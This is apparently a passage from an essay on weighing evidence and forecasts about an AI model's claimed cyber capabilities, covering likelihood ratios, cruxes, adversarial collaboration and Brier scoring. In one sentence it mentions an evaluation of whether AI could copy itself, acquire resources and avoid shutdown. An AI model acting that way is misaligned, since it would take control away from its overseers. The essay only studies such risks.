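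A much better model should have found more than one minor flaw in cURL, especially since Stenberg's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by late November. The ratio is 0.7 and not lower because this was only one scan. The Firefox result, in contrast, is evidence for a much better model. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), a post on Schneier's blog, quotes Mozilla as saying that a scan with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs, compared with 271 for Mythos Preview. The ratio is only 2.5 because the harness deserves some of the credit. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* explains that a harness that can run code can also discard suspected bugs that it fails to reproduce.

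Because the ratios multiply, halving any one of them lowers the result from 94% to 89%. It is more useful to ask how far a reasonable sceptic could change each ratio.

| Evidence | Ratio used | Sceptic's ratio | Result if only this ratio changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 2 | 1 | 89% |
| Aisle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 91% |
| AI Security Institute | 2 | 1 | 89% |
| Outside comparisons | 3 | 1 | 85% |
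| cURL | 0.7 | 0.4 | 91% |
| Firefox | 2.5 | 1 | 87% |

The outside comparisons affect the result most, followed by Firefox. No single change brings the result below 85%, but making all six brings it down to 17%. A reader who was slightly too generous every time could therefore be badly wrong.

### Ten commentators and one study

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one measures what its evidence adds to everything already counted. Suppose ten commentators doubt the claim because of Aisle's test. Giving each of them a separate ratio of 0.8 produces 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, which lowers even odds to a probability of 10%. Counting the test once gives 44%, which is much closer to the truth. The ten are roughly one piece of evidence because people who only repeat a study would have repeated it whether or not it was sound. A commentator who checked the transcripts would add a little more.

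In the Mythos dispute, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* lists five commentators who quoted Aisle's test.

Evidence in the model's favour overlapped too. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, called Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits a "step-change", but they work at Anthropic, and some of them also wrote the April announcement. Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks includes scores from the AI Security Institute, ExploitBench and XBOW, so entering the index separately in the calculation would count those tests twice.

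Even the six lines in the calculation are not fully independent. Anthropic wrote the announcement, and the testers who produced the other three favourable results got their access from Anthropic. If it tended to choose testers who were likely to be impressed, all of those ratios are too high.

A crude correction is to take the square root of the product, 16.8, which is about 4.1 and gives a probability of 80%. This would be exactly right if every piece of evidence had been counted twice, since double counting squares the product. In practice, the favourable results probably overlap more than the unfavourable ones, and taking the root of only the four favourable ratios gives 75%. If the starting odds are not even, they should be left out of the square root.

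The claim also joins two skills, and Mythos Preview's lead was much clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them. A reader can split the claim and choose new ratios for each half:

| Evidence | Better at finding flaws | Better at exploiting them |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 1.5 | 3 |
| Aisle | 0.6 | 1 |
| AI Security Institute | 1 | 2 |
| Outside comparisons | 1.5 | 6 |
| cURL | 0.6 | 1 |
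| Firefox | 2.5 | 1 |
| Product | 2.0 | 36 |
| Probability after the square root | 59% | 86% |

If the claim means a clear lead in both skills, its probability should be no higher than 59%, because two things cannot be more likely together than the less likely one is alone. The 80% fits a looser reading, that Mythos Preview was clearly better at the whole job of getting from an unknown flaw to a working attack.

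### Find the fact behind the disagreement

Two people who have written down their ratios can compare them line by line. Suppose an official uses the original ratios and a practitioner is less impressed. Both start at even odds and take the square root.

| Evidence | Official | Practitioner | Official's ratio divided by practitioner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Aisle | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
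| AI Security Institute | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Outside comparisons | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| cURL | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Probability | 80% | 46% | |

The practitioner and the official differ most over the two code scans. Accepting the official's ratios for just those two would raise the practitioner's estimate from 46% to 67%. Arguing about Aisle's test would waste their time, despite the public attention it got.

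They should then ask each other how many of the 271 Firefox flaws Opus 4.6 would have found with Mozilla's newer harness and the same budget. The practitioner may expect most of them, while the official may expect only a few dozen. Mozilla could check by running Opus 4.6 on the older code and counting the flaws it finds. Forecasters call a question like this a crux, because the answer should bring the two people closer together. If they expect the same count but still disagree, they are probably arguing over what "clearly better" means.

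### When opponents look for the crux together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand which results would shift each side's view. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought highly of the results. They rarely gave up their original theories, though many better understood when each side was right. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is.

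The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on a much larger dispute, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which it defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 people who were worried about this and 11 who were not. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

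The exercise ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of the most promising and longer forecasts on four.

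The two sides barely moved. The median sceptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's from 25% to 20%. The worried group's drop was partly a response to outside events, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts credited the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They also agreed about much of the future. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the median worried participant gave 40%. But the sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group reasoned from the many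 species that died out after humans arrived.

One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. The questions most useful to the worried side were mostly about AI safety research, while the sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

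The participants were few, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly, so other disputes may be easier to narrow. The Mythos dispute should be easier because claim 4 could be tested in weeks, without waiting until 2100. The exercise suggests that Anthropic and Aisle should each name a result that would change their minds, because one experiment may not persuade both. Anthropic could name the rerun of Opus 4.6 on Firefox, and Aisle could name a test of its scanner on programs that no model has seen.

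One of the sceptics wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because both risks were far too high. People with such different forecasts can still support the same action.

### Sort the measures into three stages

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model as "a national security risk requiring urgent action". How urgent an action is depends on its downsides and whether it would still help if the alarm proved false.

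Some measures are worth taking whether cheap models can already find flaws or only Mythos Preview can. Suppose faster patching costs a bank $2 million a year and prevents $3 million in losses from ordinary attackers. The bank should do it even if Mythos Preview adds no risk, so its staff do not need to agree on how likely that is. After its April tests, the AI Security Institute mostly recommended measures of this kind, including regular security updates, access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging.

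Stenberg shows that people can agree on what to do while disagreeing about the claim. In the post that dismissed the hype around Mythos Preview, he also warned that projects that don't scan their code with AI leave attackers time to find the flaws first. Scanning still takes up people's time, because someone has to check the results. After Anthropic's service sent cURL 45 mostly trivial reports in November, he thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if that continued. An organisation should limit its scanning so that its staff can check all the results.

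Other measures are cheap to prepare but expensive to use. A bank could choose which staff would move to emergency patching and rehearse the move with them, but leave them in their current jobs. If the preparation costs $100,000 and would save $5 million in an emergency, it is worthwhile if the chance of an emergency is above 2%. The bank should also decide in advance what would trigger the plan, because people argue badly about this during a crisis.

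The organisation should hold off on the most expensive measures, and those that are hard to reverse, until it has the result of a specific test. It has to specify the test, who will run it and what score counts. It also needs a deadline, since the test may never happen. If the deadline passes without a result, the people in charge should decide on the evidence they have, so that the decision isn't postponed indefinitely.

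| Measure | Stage | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch faster, restrict access, keep logs | Do now | Nothing further |
| Scan code with AI tools already on sale | Do now, within the staff's capacity | Nothing further |
| Move staff to emergency patching | Prepare and hold | Decoy servers record attacks on three new flaws within a day of disclosure in one month |
| Pay much more to scan all code with Mythos Preview | Wait | A matched-conditions test finds it clearly better at equal cost |
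| Require official approval before a model's release | Wait | A model beats active defenders in at least 3 of 30 attempts on a cyber range |

An agreed trigger also keeps the most alarmed person from deciding for everyone. Suppose ten regulators can each impose the same costly rule, and each has an independent 10% chance of overestimating the danger enough to do so. The chance that at least one does is 65%. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* argues that rational people can allow for this problem even without communicating. AI companies face the reverse problem, because the company least worried about dangerous models may be the first to release one.

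### How the official and the practitioner can agree

The official, at 80%, and the practitioner, at 46%, work for the same bank and have to decide whether to pay for the expensive scans. They agree on the costs, which put the bank's threshold for acting at 85%. Both estimates are below that, so both people should wait.

They also agree on a test that is ten times as likely to favour Mythos Preview if the claim is true as if it is false. For simplicity, suppose that an unfavourable result would be equally strong evidence against the claim.

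| | Official | Practitioner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 80% | 46% | Wait |
| After a favourable result | 98% | 89% | Pay for the scans |
| After an unfavourable result | 29% | 8% | Do not pay |

They can both sign the plan before the test, even though the official expects to pay and the practitioner does not. The test has to be strong enough to move the more doubtful of them past the threshold. A result with a likelihood ratio of 2 would leave the practitioner at 63%, still below the threshold, and they would be arguing again.

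The plan does not work for every measure. If the threshold were 60%, the official should act immediately and the practitioner should wait. They could look for a cheaper or more reversible version, such as scanning one department's code for a month. If there isn't one, someone with the authority has to decide.

### A one-page record

People tend to remember having been closer to the truth than they were, so a forecast should be in writing before the result arrives. One page is enough. In June 2026, the official could have written:

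| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In a matched-conditions test on unseen code, Mythos Preview finds and exploits at least 50% more serious flaws than any other model available in April 2026 |
| Probability | 80%, on 12 June 2026 |
| Would raise it to 90% | Opus 4.6, rerun with the newer harness, finds fewer than 50 of the 271 Firefox flaws |
| Would lower it to 60% | The same rerun finds more than 200 |
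| Action that depends on it | Paying for the expensive scans, at 85% or above |
| Who decides the outcome | A tester whom neither side employs |
| Review date | 7 April 2027; void if nobody has run the test |

The entries are consistent only if the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, average out to the present 80%. Suppose a result between 50 and 200 would leave the probability unchanged, one below 50 would raise it by ten points, and one above 200 would lower it by 20. The official must then consider a result below 50 twice as likely as one above 200. Someone who is sure that the next piece of evidence will raise the probability should raise it now.

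When the outcome is known, the Brier score measures how far off the forecast was. For a forecast p, the score is:

> (p − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. With a forecast of 80%, the official would score 0.04 if the claim came true and 0.64 if it did not.

The official gets the best expected score by writing the probability they actually believe. If they believe 80% and write 80%, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. If they write 100% to sound confident, the expected score is 0.20, which is worse.

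One forecast reveals little about anyone's judgement, so the scores should be averaged over many. Suppose both people had also made these four forecasts in April 2026, all of which had an answer by early December:

| Claim | Outcome | Official | Practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer matches Mythos Preview within a year | True | 90% | 70% |
| AI has no operational part in most threat reports that Rapid7 tracks in the third quarter | True | 50% | 90% |
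| Attackers start exploiting at least 50% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year | False | 60% | 10% |
| One operator uses AI agents to break into 100 organisations by the end of November | True | 70% | 30% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The practitioner did slightly better overall, with much better forecasts about ordinary attacks. The official did better on rival models and on what a lone attacker could do. Four forecasts are far too few to choose between them. If the practitioner had given the last claim 20% instead of 30%, the official would have done better overall.
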